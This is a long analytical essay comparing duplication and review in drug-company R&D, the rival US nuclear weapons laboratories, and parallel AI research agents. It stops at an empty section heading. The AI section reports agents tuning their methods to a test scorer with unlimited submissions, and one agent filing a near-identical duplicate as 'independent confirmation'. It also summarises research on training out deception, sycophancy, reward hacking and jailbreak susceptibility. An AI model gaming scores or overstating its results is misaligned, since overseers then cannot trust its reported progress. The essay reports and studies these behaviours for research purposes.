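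Companies have to register the date by which they expect a trial to finish, so Guenzel and Liu could measure delays. The average delay was nearly a year. A delay longer by one standard deviation lowered the chance that a company would drop the project by about 4 percentage points. But a delay that taught the company nothing about the drug should, if anything, have made it less keen to continue, because delays usually use up some of a drug's patent life.

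Guenzel and Liu found that delays caused by crowded trial sites also made companies more likely to continue with a drug, even when the crowding came entirely from trials for other diseases. When a hospital takes on many more trials, each one has more trouble finding patients and staff, which has little to do with whether any of the drugs is good. They studied these delays to rule out the possibility that companies persevere longest with their best drugs and that those trials run late for the same reason. Outside analysts also did not forecast higher sales or better odds of approval for late projects.

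The effect was nearly the same at companies with more than ten projects, so it does not come from managers having nothing else to work on. It was about twice as large when the chief executive had been in charge since the trial began as when a new one had taken over, though this difference was only marginally statistically significant. The effect was also stronger when the chief executive's wealth depended more on the share price, possibly because these executives feared that investors would take a termination as bad news.

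These results give less reason to expect headquarters to end projects that the units will not end. A chief executive is senior to the project's managers but may have approved the project and defended it for years. Guenzel and Liu cite a 1976 laboratory study in which Barry Staw found that people stuck more firmly to an imaginary research investment if they had chosen it themselves. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found similar behaviour after mergers. Stock market movements sometimes made an acquisition more expensive after the companies had signed a binding agreement, and buyers who had paid more for this reason were less likely to sell the business later.

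Longer delays led companies to start fewer new projects, particularly in other disease areas. In an organization with several units, the researchers who miss out on funding may therefore work in a different unit from the delayed project, and may never learn why their idea wasn't funded.

### Rewards for moving forward

Headquarters sometimes makes the problem worse by rewarding managers for the number of projects they advance. In *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) collected the pay policies of 42 large drug companies. The share that tied executives' pay to research goals, such as moving a certain number of drugs into the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. These goals typically determined about a quarter of variable pay, and companies often passed them down to teams and individuals.

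Da Rin and colleagues then compared drugs that companies had invented with drugs they had licensed from others. The companies' own drugs were less likely to succeed in Phase II, and most of the gap came from companies with this kind of pay. Annual bonuses had more effect than long-term rewards. The study found no clear trend before a company introduced the scheme, so it is less likely that companies adopted it because their own drugs were already doing badly.

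The pay schemes did not lower the success of in-house drugs in Phase I or Phase III, which fits an explanation based on what managers know. Before Phase I, a company has fairly standard safety data. Before Phase III, it has the results of a substantial trial and is about to spend a great deal, so senior people look closely. Before Phase II, the team often knows more than its superiors about how weak the evidence is. Licensed drugs generally do better partly because companies seem to license better-than-average candidates, but companies with and without the pay schemes were about equally good at choosing them.

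The people running a project also risk little by continuing. According to The Medicine Maker, Richard Peck and colleagues (2015) set out to explain why companies sometimes apply to begin human trials despite unpromising data. They observed, in a passage Da Rin and colleagues quote, that everyone accepts late failures as part of a risky business and may even praise the team for persevering. A manager who stops a drug early, by contrast, has to defend the decision but can never prove it was right.

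AstraZeneca reported in 2014 that 5 of the 28 projects that had failed in Phase II for lack of efficacy had entered that phase on weak clinical evidence. The company suspected that targets based on the number of projects had encouraged teams to move them forward to meet yearly goals. Bloomberg's *Big Pharma Grants License to Kill Drug Programs as Costs Surge* (2018) quotes Hal Barron, then head of research at GlaxoSmithKline, as saying, "If you reward progression, you will get progression."

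*First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (2026) reports that companies still reward project leaders for how quickly compounds advance, which encourages them to skip small studies of how a drug works in the body. Such studies are a cheap way to find out that a drug does not work, so leaders who skip them are less likely to find a reason to end a project.

Headquarters is more tempted to use a count of this kind when units compete, because it seems a fair way to compare them. The count would also give each unit a reason to match the other units' numbers. Da Rin and colleagues did not measure competition between units, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

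### How long companies take to stop

*Pulling the Plug* (Subramanian, Lévesque and van de Vrande, 2020) examined how long drug companies around the world took to discontinue 1,274 early-stage projects. According to a summary from Rotterdam School of Management (2021), companies stopped these projects sooner if they had a relatively large portfolio of drugs in late-stage development, whatever the size of their early-discovery team.

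That fits the results for cancer drugs, since a company with other drugs to work on can more easily let one go. But the results could also have another cause. Late-stage trials are expensive, and the people running them compete with the discovery teams for money, so a project may end early because the late-stage side of the company has more influence, not because anybody judged the project correctly. The time a company takes to end a project doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the project should have ended.

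Companies with many collaborative deals took longer to stop projects, which is consistent with the finding that alliances did not make early-stage companies more selective. One reason, according to Da Rin and colleagues, is that a licensing contract may oblige the larger company to make a reasonable effort to develop the drug, and the smaller one can sue if it does not. Joint projects between units in the same organization rarely involve lawsuits, but ending one still means upsetting a colleague whose help the unit may need later. The collaborations that headquarters encouraged might therefore be among the hardest projects to close.

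### AstraZeneca and Lilly

AstraZeneca is the best-known case of a company that learned to end its own projects. Mene Pangalos told Bloomberg that he had shut down roughly half of the projects in the pipeline after arriving as head of research about eight years earlier. He said that good terminations come from testing a hypothesis and accepting the result. Ending these projects was probably easier because he had not started them, and he acknowledged that new managers often cut projects they inherit. But he also kept the number of projects down afterwards and looked for partners to develop the doubtful ones.

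According to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018), 19% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates completed Phase III in 2012–2016, compared with 4% in 2005–2010.

Closing projects cannot explain the whole rise to 19%. Suppose a company has 100 candidates, of which four will succeed, and closes 50 without losing any of the four. Its success rate rises from 4% to 8%. To reach 19% by closing projects alone, it would have to close about 79 and still keep all four. AstraZeneca also changed how it chose biological targets and patients and how it tested for safety, among other things. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), in a dispute about animal testing, also warns against crediting any single part of the reform.

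A company's success rate can also rise when it closes a good project, which makes the rate an odd measure of whether it is stopping the right ones. If the company with 100 candidates kept only 16 and three succeeded, its rate would be nearly 19%, but it would have one drug fewer. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that AstraZeneca's figures cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, where it is presumably easier to tell early whether something will work.

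In 2001 Eli Lilly tried to solve the problem by designing an autonomous unit, called Chorus, to handle only the early stage of development. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) argues that at this stage a company should look for the truth about a product and eliminate bad bets, and that later it should make the most of the products that remain. Chorus took molecules from selection to proof of concept, when there is some evidence that they work in patients, and recommended only the strongest for full development.

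*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports that Chorus had about 40 employees and 15 to 17 projects, and spent around three-quarters of its budget on outside contractors. This arrangement should make it easier to stop a project. When a molecule fails, the unit can end a contract without dismissing a colleague, and its staff can start on the next molecule. If a molecule succeeds, the unit hands it over, so nobody at Chorus can expect to spend a career on it. In terms of the rule, *b* is small and the unit keeps most of *A*.

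In *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*, Owens, Raddad and colleagues (2015) reported substantial improvements in time and cost over Chorus's first ten years. *Changing R&D models* puts the unit's productivity at 3 to 10 times that of Lilly's usual model. The size of the gain is uncertain because Owens and several co-authors worked for Lilly, and because it is hard to know whether Chorus received molecules as difficult as everyone else's.

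Chorus also created a new rivalry. Pharma Intelligence's *Lilly's Chorus Experiment* describes Lilly's main research group as sceptical and even anxious about Chorus. This was one reason Chorus teamed up with a venture capital fund to obtain more molecules. The main group's anxiety is understandable, because a team that gives its molecule to a unit whose job is to find likely failures may lose the project and look foolish. Other groups in the organization may therefore withhold projects from such a unit, even if it is good at stopping the weak ones.

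### Stopping good projects too soon

An organization that tries hard to avoid late terminations will sometimes close a project that would have succeeded. Rivalry between units can also cause this error. Suppose the drug in the earlier example had a 20% chance of success. Continuing would be worth 10 to the organization, while the released resources would be worth only 5. But a sibling unit that expects to get those resources gains if the project stops and loses nothing if a good drug is abandoned. It therefore has a reason to tell headquarters the project is hopeless, just as the project's own team has a reason to say it is promising.

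Companies stop many projects for reasons unrelated to whether the drug works. Da Rin and colleagues cite one analysis of 30 drug companies in which such reasons accounted for 20% of terminations. In their own data, a change of priorities was the recorded reason 15 to 19 percentage points more often for drugs the company had invented than for drugs it had licensed. Many of these decisions may have been right, because a drug can work and still not be worth selling. But Da Rin and colleagues also cite David Robinson's (2008) argument that companies are prone to take money away from "longshots", projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. On this view, a company may license a longshot partly because the contract stops its own headquarters from moving the project's money elsewhere.

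Unusual projects are probably the most at risk. Rotterdam School of Management reports that companies were quicker to stop work on drugs that either few or many others were developing than on those in between. Moren Lévesque, who co-wrote *Pulling the Plug*, told York University that companies should delay stopping the projects in the middle, but warned that drugs for rare diseases might then never reach patients without help from governments. Guenzel and Liu found that reluctance to stop projects had a benefit here, since the resulting delays made companies more likely to bring to market drugs for diseases that lacked other treatments.

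The two errors also differ in how much a single mistake can cost. In the example, running one more trial can cost the organization at most 35 (the 30 it spends and the 5 it could have earned elsewhere), and it can still stop after that. Ending a drug project that would have succeeded costs it 165. The rule accounts for this difference through *p* and *X*, but only if the estimates are honest, and a manager under pressure to cut may well underestimate both. Headquarters should also count a project's value as insurance in case a sibling unit's attempt fails, which reviewing projects one at a time will miss.

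Organizations never find out about most of the good projects they have closed. A failed Phase III trial is expensive and public, while a drug abandoned in Phase I leaves no record of what it might have done. DrugBaron's *Managing failure is the key to success*, a post on an industry blog, notes that when a company ends a project, it often cannot tell whether it is saving millions or killing a future blockbuster. The evidence is probably biased as a result, since researchers can count projects that ended too late much more easily than those that ended too early. Companies that pass their doubtful projects to outside partners, as AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline have done, get some information about premature terminations, because a partner may succeed with a drug they had given up on.

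## Rival laboratories as each other's reviewers

A drug company that continues a project eventually learns from a trial whether the drug works. The American laboratories that design nuclear warheads could run a comparable test until 1992, when the United States stopped test explosions. Like alignment teams, they now have no decisive experiment to settle a dispute, and each laboratory relies on its rival to find its mistakes.

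The nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, dates from 1943. The government founded a second at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos competition. *Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Rezendes, 1992), testimony to Congress from its own auditors, called the two laboratories' research facilities "deliberately redundant". A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts for both. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy, oversees all three.

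### Checking work and competing for a prize

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) is the fullest public account of how the laboratories check each other. The members of the committee that wrote it held security clearances and visited all three sites. They insist that design competition is distinct from peer review, in which people who could have done the work, but took no part in it, check it for mistakes. In a design competition, independent teams each try to produce the best warhead for a given set of requirements.

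A reviewer who finds a flaw in a design usually tells the designers, who can fix it. A competitor has little reason to suggest a repair and may win the project by pointing out the flaw to the customer.

During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed intensely for each new weapon, and formal reviews were less common. A National Academies committee called a test explosion "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", and the results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. But a test was a fairly crude check because it showed whether a design worked, often without showing why. The committee thinks that tests would have found few, if any, of the problems that reviewers have found since.

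The two laboratories now depend on computer simulations, which are always imperfect. They use different codes and make different assumptions about the physics, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to appear in the other, and similar answers give them more reason to trust the result. When the answers differ, the laboratories try to find out why, and usually understand the weapon better afterwards.

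Sandia needs this kind of check less because it can still test most of what it designs. It also has no American counterpart that could provide one. In a case Sandia described to the committee, its own reviewers missed a mathematical error in part of a safety system, but a reviewer from Britain's weapons establishment who had never worked on weapons systems found it. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a good reviewer need not be a rival, or even a specialist, provided they do not share the designers' habits.

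### Assessing the W76 twice

The laboratories' first intensive review after the end of testing was the dual revalidation of the W76, a Navy warhead, in 1996 and 1997. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico site, and the other from Livermore and Sandia's California site. Each team reviewed the warhead's design, test history and past inspection results to judge whether it still met the military's requirements and which parts needed replacing.

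This came close to doing the whole job twice, but the teams were not completely independent because the two Sandia groups relied mainly on the same component specialists in Albuquerque.

The exercise was competitive in spirit, but no contract depended on it, and the laboratories presented it to the committee as peer review. It also helped shape the process that NNSA now uses to refurbish warheads. Smaller, less formal reviews replaced it because people found them less cumbersome. That may have been sensible, but it is hard to be sure, because an error that a lighter review misses may stay hidden for decades.

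### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a mid-2000s plan for warheads that would be easier to make and maintain than Cold War ones, and that the laboratories could certify without a test explosion. Los Alamos and Livermore each drew up a design with its Sandia partner. Inside Defense reported that Livermore won after a hard-fought competition. Congress cancelled the program before anyone built a prototype.

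Both designs were innovative, according to the National Academies, but the contest left deep resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that remained in 2015.

The report describes the review differently in two places. According to its third chapter, each team criticized the other's design in a large meeting attended by the designers, their managers, and staff from NNSA and the Pentagon. Both designs improved substantially as a result, but holding the review rather early and in front of that audience caused the bad feeling. According to the report's summary, the experts had no opportunity to criticize each other's ideas through peer review between the laboratories, or to answer criticisms at a technical level, before the final designs were formally presented.

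Read literally, these accounts conflict over whether the experts criticized each other's designs. The fourth chapter suggests a way to reconcile them, because it blames a review format "with broad participation early in the process". The experts probably did criticize each other, but only in front of the people who would choose and use the warhead, with no private meeting first where a team could have answered an objection or corrected a fault. On this reading, the summary is right that proper peer review did not take place, but its wording could easily suggest that there was no criticism at all. Peercy and Dahlburg (2016), the committee's co-chairs, repeated the summary's version to Congress in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* and called the episode a setback to cooperation between the laboratories.

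The format was probably only one of the causes. Losing a major project would have hurt under any rules, and the committee thought the cancellation made things worse because neither side ever learned whether the winning design was practical.

For future contests, the National Academies recommended that NNSA publish its requirements and selection criteria in advance, and let the laboratories review each other's work and respond before outsiders see it. They expected this to cost nothing extra. The early review would let designers correct mistakes in private, but the prize would still influence the reviewers. A team that explains a flaw privately helps its rival win, so it may prefer to save its best objections for the public meeting. NNSA could discourage this by ignoring any objection a team could have raised earlier.

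### Review without a winner

In 2008 the directors of the two laboratories and NNSA set up the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. Congress later authorized and funded it, although the U.S. Code permits but does not require NNSA to establish assessment teams.

Each director has to write an annual letter on the condition of the warheads their laboratory is responsible for. To prepare it, the director asks a team at the other laboratory for an assessment. The team uses its own methods and models and reports directly to the director who asked. No funding decision follows from the findings, and neither laboratory wins or loses, so under the sharing condition in section 2, even a small reward makes sharing worthwhile.

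The reviewers learn more about the weapon they assess and can apply some of this knowledge to their own. If the weapon later develops a fault, a second team already knows it well and can help. Several current and former directors told the committee that an important reason the arrangement succeeded was that it had no winner.

The process was still running when *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) described its yearly schedule at Los Alamos. Four teams from Livermore each assess one Los Alamos weapon. They give a preliminary report to the technical staff in April and to a deputy director in July, then brief the director in August. The staff therefore have about four months to respond before their director hears the findings, which is roughly the opportunity the competing designers lacked.

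The annual letter must summarize these findings. It goes to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of their two departments, and the President later forwards it to Congress. A serious criticism could therefore damage a laboratory's reputation with the people who fund it, though the stakes are lower than in a contest.

A review with no prize may also be too gentle. Livermore's reviewers know that Los Alamos is assessing Livermore's weapons under the same arrangement, and neither laboratory gains much from embarrassing the other. The "red team" that the law has required in the annual assessment since 2003 may help, because its job is to attack the laboratory's conclusions. But its members come from all three laboratories, so they belong to the same small community as the people they criticize.

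The committee looked for problems that peer review had failed to catch and found no clear examples. This is only weak evidence that the reviews work, because without test explosions an error that both laboratories missed might never be discovered.

### What the reviews cost

Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year, or about 15 a week. The figure is rough because the laboratories counted in different ways. About half of the reviews are internal, and the rest involve people from another laboratory or from outside the weapons program. Staff spend substantial time preparing for the reviews and responding to them.

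Few of these reviews have led to a major change of plan. One exception was at Sandia, where review teams looking for savings on a bomb refurbishment found an option that cut the cost by more than $1 billion.

In the committee's view, a large part of the benefit comes from preparing for reviews. People who know that experts will question them recalculate everything and often notice problems themselves. Counting only the errors that reviewers found would therefore undervalue the reviews. But people might prepare just as carefully for any reviewers who could catch their errors, which weakens the case for keeping a rival laboratory. Such reviewers are hard to find, because hardly anyone outside the two laboratories can design a warhead. A second laboratory can also calculate the same weapon's performance separately, which ordinary reviewers cannot do.

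The National Academies accept that keeping two independent design teams costs extra and say the benefits probably outweigh it, but give no figure. Rezendes reported a 1991 estimate that merging some of the laboratories' facilities and functions would save $50 million to $100 million a year within three to five years. The laboratories, which strongly preferred to remain separate, made the estimate themselves, and it did not cover closing either of them. No one had yet worked out what the mergers would cost.

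### Sharing and independence

The laboratories could save money and time by sharing more of their work. Staff and managers now often move from one laboratory to the other, and the Department of Energy encourages the two to share computer codes and ways of analysing results. According to the National Academies, some observers worry that this will compromise the laboratories' independence.

Section 3 showed that a second research team adds less when it tends to fail along with the first. Similarly, a second opinion is less useful when both laboratories tend to make the same errors. Suppose each laboratory gets an assessment wrong 10% of the time. If they share nothing, their errors might be independent. If they share a code that causes half of each laboratory's errors, then when one is wrong, the other often will be too.

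| | Nothing shared | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.3% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9.5% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.3% |

Sharing the code makes the laboratories agree more often but makes their agreement less reliable. If two wrong assessments always match, laboratories that share nothing agree 82% of the time and are wrong in about one of every 82 agreements, while laboratories that share the code agree about 91% of the time and are wrong in about one of every 17. People in the laboratories would probably see this as progress, since they would have fewer disputes to resolve.

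Sharing may also make each laboratory's own work more accurate. But if two independent models are each wrong 10% of the time, a single pooled model would have to be wrong only 1% of the time to leave as few undetected errors. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of independence, because it assumes that the laboratories always work out which of them is wrong when they disagree, and they may not be able to without a test explosion.

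The laboratories had disagreed for years about how plutonium behaves, and used fundamentally different approaches to describe it. By comparing how well each approach fitted the data, they settled some of the disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. They also disagreed about how plutonium ages, until somebody with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a method that both adopted. These are among the committee's best examples of successful review. But each time the laboratories settle on one method, they lose one way of checking each other's results, and any flaw in that method affects both.

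The teams can reduce the problem by finishing their own calculations before seeing each other's. Disagreements can then still show up, and the teams can share everything to find the cause. The annual assessments work roughly this way. This short delay in sharing is useful, but hiding a result to protect a unit's budget helps nobody else. Over many years, though, even careful comparisons will tend to make the two laboratories' methods more alike.

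Two laboratories can share expensive equipment and still analyse the measurements separately. In 1992 the Department of Energy asked Los Alamos to equip a planned test facility with instruments that Livermore needed, so that both might use it later. A badly calibrated instrument would mislead both laboratories, but sharing instruments seems less risky than sharing all the reasoning from measurement to conclusion.

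The National Academies advised the laboratories to keep independent design teams with different approaches and methods, and advised laboratory directors to watch who sits on review panels. The advice about panels seems too weak on its own, because reviewers from two laboratories may still run the same code.

### Calls for a single laboratory

Critics have questioned the need for two laboratories since the end of the Cold War. In 2005 a task force of the Secretary of Energy's advisory board complained of redundant facilities and "excessive competition between the weapons labs", in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Complex Reconfiguration* (2006). The task force proposed opening duplicated facilities to staff from every laboratory and putting the most powerful computers at one site. It left open whether the country would need two design laboratories in the long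 run. According to *Washington Monthly*, some members privately favoured only one, which would almost certainly have meant closing Livermore, the smaller of the two.

Mello (2014), of the disarmament organization Los Alamos Study Group, called the two laboratories largely redundant and argued that excessive duplication leads them to inflate their missions. Mello accepted that peer review was good, so the disagreement is partly about how much duplication peer review requires.

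The laboratories' own advice on this question deserves some suspicion. When Congress asked for the 2005 study, a House committee wanted outsiders to do it because earlier insider reviews had produced "predictable but not very credible" recommendations to keep everything as it was. The National Academies' committee was more mixed, with both Michael Anastasio, who had directed both laboratories, and David Overskei, who had chaired the 2005 task force.

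The strongest objection to the claim that review needs two institutions is that a single laboratory could in principle keep two teams with separate models and still save on buildings and security. But the teams would share a director, who would have to pay for both to work on the same question every year and could end the arrangement in one tight budget. Closing Livermore would require a much more deliberate decision.

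The savings are uncertain too. The Congressional Research Service thought the task force's cost estimates might be optimistic, and reported that political opposition could prevent sites from closing. If it did, two laboratories might stay open whether or not their reviews were worth the money.

### The two laboratories since 2015

The government has kept both laboratories, and there are still no signs that it has resumed nuclear explosions. In late 2025 President Trump ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) found it unclear whether the order meant nuclear explosions. On September 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) set off chemical explosives in Nevada in an experiment meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) still expects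 to certify its new W87-1 warhead without a nuclear explosion.

Design work has increased since the National Academies complained that the laboratories had too little of it. In early 2025, NNSA chose Livermore to design another warhead, the W80-5, for a sea-launched cruise missile. Los Alamos National Laboratory is working on the W93, which finished its feasibility phase in March 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* describes more new weapons in NNSA's April 2026 budget request.

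The laboratories still compete for some of this work, or expect to. Before the W93 was assigned to a laboratory, Defense Daily's *LANL, LLNL Directors Won't Say Who'd Own W93 Sea-Based Warhead* reported that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors both hinted at a competition. Once one laboratory is assigned a warhead, its rival can become the reviewer. For example, Los Alamos peer-reviews the refurbished W80-4, which Livermore designed with Sandia, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *W80-4 Life Extension Program enters Phase 6.4, production engineering*.

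The laboratories are also beginning to share AI tools. *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), an article by the head of NNSA, describes a plan to link the weapons laboratories' supercomputers and use AI to improve warhead designs. In a first demonstration, scientists used one commercial AI model and computers at both Los Alamos and Livermore to design a test vehicle. Williams does not discuss how this might affect the laboratories' independence, and a vehicle for collecting flight data is very different from a warhead. But if both laboratories came to rely on the same AI model to write and check their simulations, both sets of reviewers could miss a flaw in the model, much as they could miss a flaw in a shared code.

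## Duplication and sharing among parallel AI research agents

Copies of the same AI model working as researchers are likely to have the same ideas and the same flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on one alignment problem. Each ran as an agent, a program that plans and carries out its own work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the experiment for general readers, and the original paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details relevant to coordination.

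### The problem and the result

The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face it themselves if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (ceiling − teacher's result)

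The ceiling is the strong student's accuracy when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Each agent had a separate workspace, but all of them posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to shared storage. They could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. Each agent was given a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each piece of training data carried, and then chose its own experiments.

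Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, after about 800 hours of combined work at a cost of roughly $18,000. The comparison slightly favors the agents, since unlimited scoring let them tune their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on coding (0.47). The second best worked on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

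Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the best and report that it scored 0.78 on the original task. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested this way.

### Agents without assigned directions

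Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. It improved more slowly than the team with assigned directions, and its final score was lower, though still almost three times the human score.

To see how much the agents' ideas overlapped, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the entropy of the agents' ideas at each point:

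*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of agents working in family *i*. Entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents are working in one family and about 3.2 bits if each is in a different one. In the team without directions it collapsed quickly, as the agents crowded into a few families, self-training above all. The team with directions stayed spread out.

As with research teams that fail together, a ninth agent adds little if it is trying what the other eight are trying.

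Progress was much worse when the agents received more detailed instructions. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out. They asked for a varied list, but a large share of the ideas involved self-training. Many ideas also sounded sensible but failed, and agents free to choose their own ideas would have dropped them after the first bad results.

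The benefit of assigned directions rests on one team of each kind, so its size is uncertain.

### Did the forum help?

Comparing the two teams can't show what effect the forum had, because both teams had one. The forum may have caused some of the convergence, if agents read about a success and copied it. But nine copies of one model may also have the same ideas whether or not they communicate. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparison with a team without a forum, and Wen and colleagues did not report one.

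Putting a copy of every finding in each agent's workspace worked better than a database that agents searched by keyword or a remote search service that they could query in their own words. With the copies, agents came across useful findings they would not have known to look for. A human laboratory's project directory probably has the same weakness as the keyword database, because people have to know what to look for.

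A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), did remove the forum. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Other agents first wrote a literature survey for the whole team. Each of the five then repeatedly proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and posted the code and result to the forum, which had a leaderboard. A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

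For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search without the forum and leaderboard. The best of the first 150 methods closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% when the agents could see each other's results. This is the only direct evidence in either study that sharing helped, and it is weak, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than 6.2 points. In another variation, the agents lost internet access but kept the literature survey, and their score rose to 29.4%, a gain of about six points that, like the loss without the forum, could be due to chance.

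Larger shared records have not been shown to speed up discovery either. *Agora* (2026) describes one with 1,703 contributions from people and AI agents, including failed experiments, but acknowledges that showing a speedup would require matched comparisons.

### How long variety lasts

The five agents also converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Anthropic notes that the agents mostly settled on methods the literature already favoured. Human researchers who read the same papers might do the same.

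Chen and colleagues tested whether different starting points would prevent this. They ran 21 teams of five agents on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas started with more variety than those with one (1.9 bits of entropy versus 1.5), but lost the advantage within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of a team's last eleven methods belong to one family. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though the differences were within the margin of error.

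This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which assigning different directions kept the agents from pursuing the same ideas and improved the result. But the human ideas were detailed proposals, whereas the earlier directions were vague and the agents could abandon them for anything that clearly worked better. The two experiments also used different models and problems. The later test had more runs but covered only one kind of misbehaviour, so I would not conclude from it that assigning directions is useless.

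Convergence may also be less harmful than it seems. Across the ten searches, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. On two kinds of misbehaviour, they switched to another training method about halfway through, once it performed better. Agents that use the same general method can still run different experiments, and improving a good method is often sensible.

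### When sharing speeds up a search

The clearest comparison of sharing and isolated agents comes from outside Anthropic. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave identical agents the same task and resources, and either let them share notes and results or kept them apart. On a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams of five sharing agents solved 8.0% of games on average. The best of five isolated agents solved 2.2%, and it would have taken 33 isolated agents to match the team. In a four-day contest to build the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits, four sharing agents produced a program of 1,957 bytes. The best program from four isolated agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human program was 2,461 bytes.

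Park and colleagues explain the advantage of sharing with a simple model. An isolated agent has to complete every step itself, whereas a team can take each step from whichever agent completes it first. But if agents who share start to think alike, five of them may search no more widely than one or two.

For example, suppose a problem has ten steps, and each takes a single agent one day on average, with the times varying at random. The model then gives these averages:

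| Five agents | Days to finish |
|---|---|
| Isolated, and searching independently | 6.6 |
| Sharing each step, and still searching independently | 2 |
| Sharing, but searching like two agents | 5 |
| Sharing, but searching like one agent | 10 |

Sharing can be worse than isolation if it leads all the agents to search the same way. Isolation does not help if the agents would have thought alike anyway, because five identical searches also take 10 days.

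The model also assumes that agents can tell when they have made progress. In the games and the digit contest, they could check their scores as they went. On a set of command-line tasks where they often could not, pairs that worked together succeeded 60.7% of the time, slightly less than the 62.4% for two isolated attempts. Sharing also took time to help. When Park and colleagues cut each agent's budget to a fifth on two of the games, a team of five did worse than one agent with the same total budget.

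Park and colleagues told each agent to claim a distinct approach before starting, and to keep some variation of its own after adopting another agent's approach. These instructions may have mattered a good deal. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. Agents that only shared their work produced faster programs than independent agents in five of seven cases and slower ones in the other two, one of which took 31% longer to run. Agents that shared their work and had different research roles produced the fastest programs in all seven. Zhou, Song and colleagues did not repeat the runs, but the pattern supports dividing up the work as well as sharing it.

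Copies of one model also have less variety to lose than people do. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) compared teams of identical models with teams that mixed models from three companies. When agents read each other's complete solutions, their answers became more alike within one round. This helped the identical teams slightly and hurt the mixed ones. Human teams whose members have different training are probably more like the mixed teams. However, the measured advantage of mixing models depended heavily on a single task.

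### Duplication without rivalry

Parallel AI research agents have no careers or budgets to defend, so when they duplicate each other's work, it is because they approach problems in similar ways or lack information about what the others are doing.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents adding features to a piece of software that duplicated two features within 13 minutes, although they shared notes and a log of finished attempts. The first overlap arose before either agent had a result to show. In the second, one agent had announced its plan, but the other would have seen the announcement only by rereading the right note. Afterwards, one agent recorded the duplication, and the other filed its copy as an independent confirmation. That confirmation was worth little because the two versions of the first feature were nearly identical.

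This was a coordination failure, in which everyone involved was willing to avoid the waste but lacked the information or arrangements to do so. In an incentive failure, a unit knows how to avoid the waste but does better by allowing it. Assigned directions and a reliable way to claim tasks can fix a coordination failure but not an incentive failure.

In the first section's terms, a team of agents is closer to separate units that do not compete than to rivals. It shows that a lot of duplication can remain without rivalry. The amount may differ among human researchers, since two laboratories are rarely as alike as two copies of Claude.

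### Withholding, lobbying and stopping

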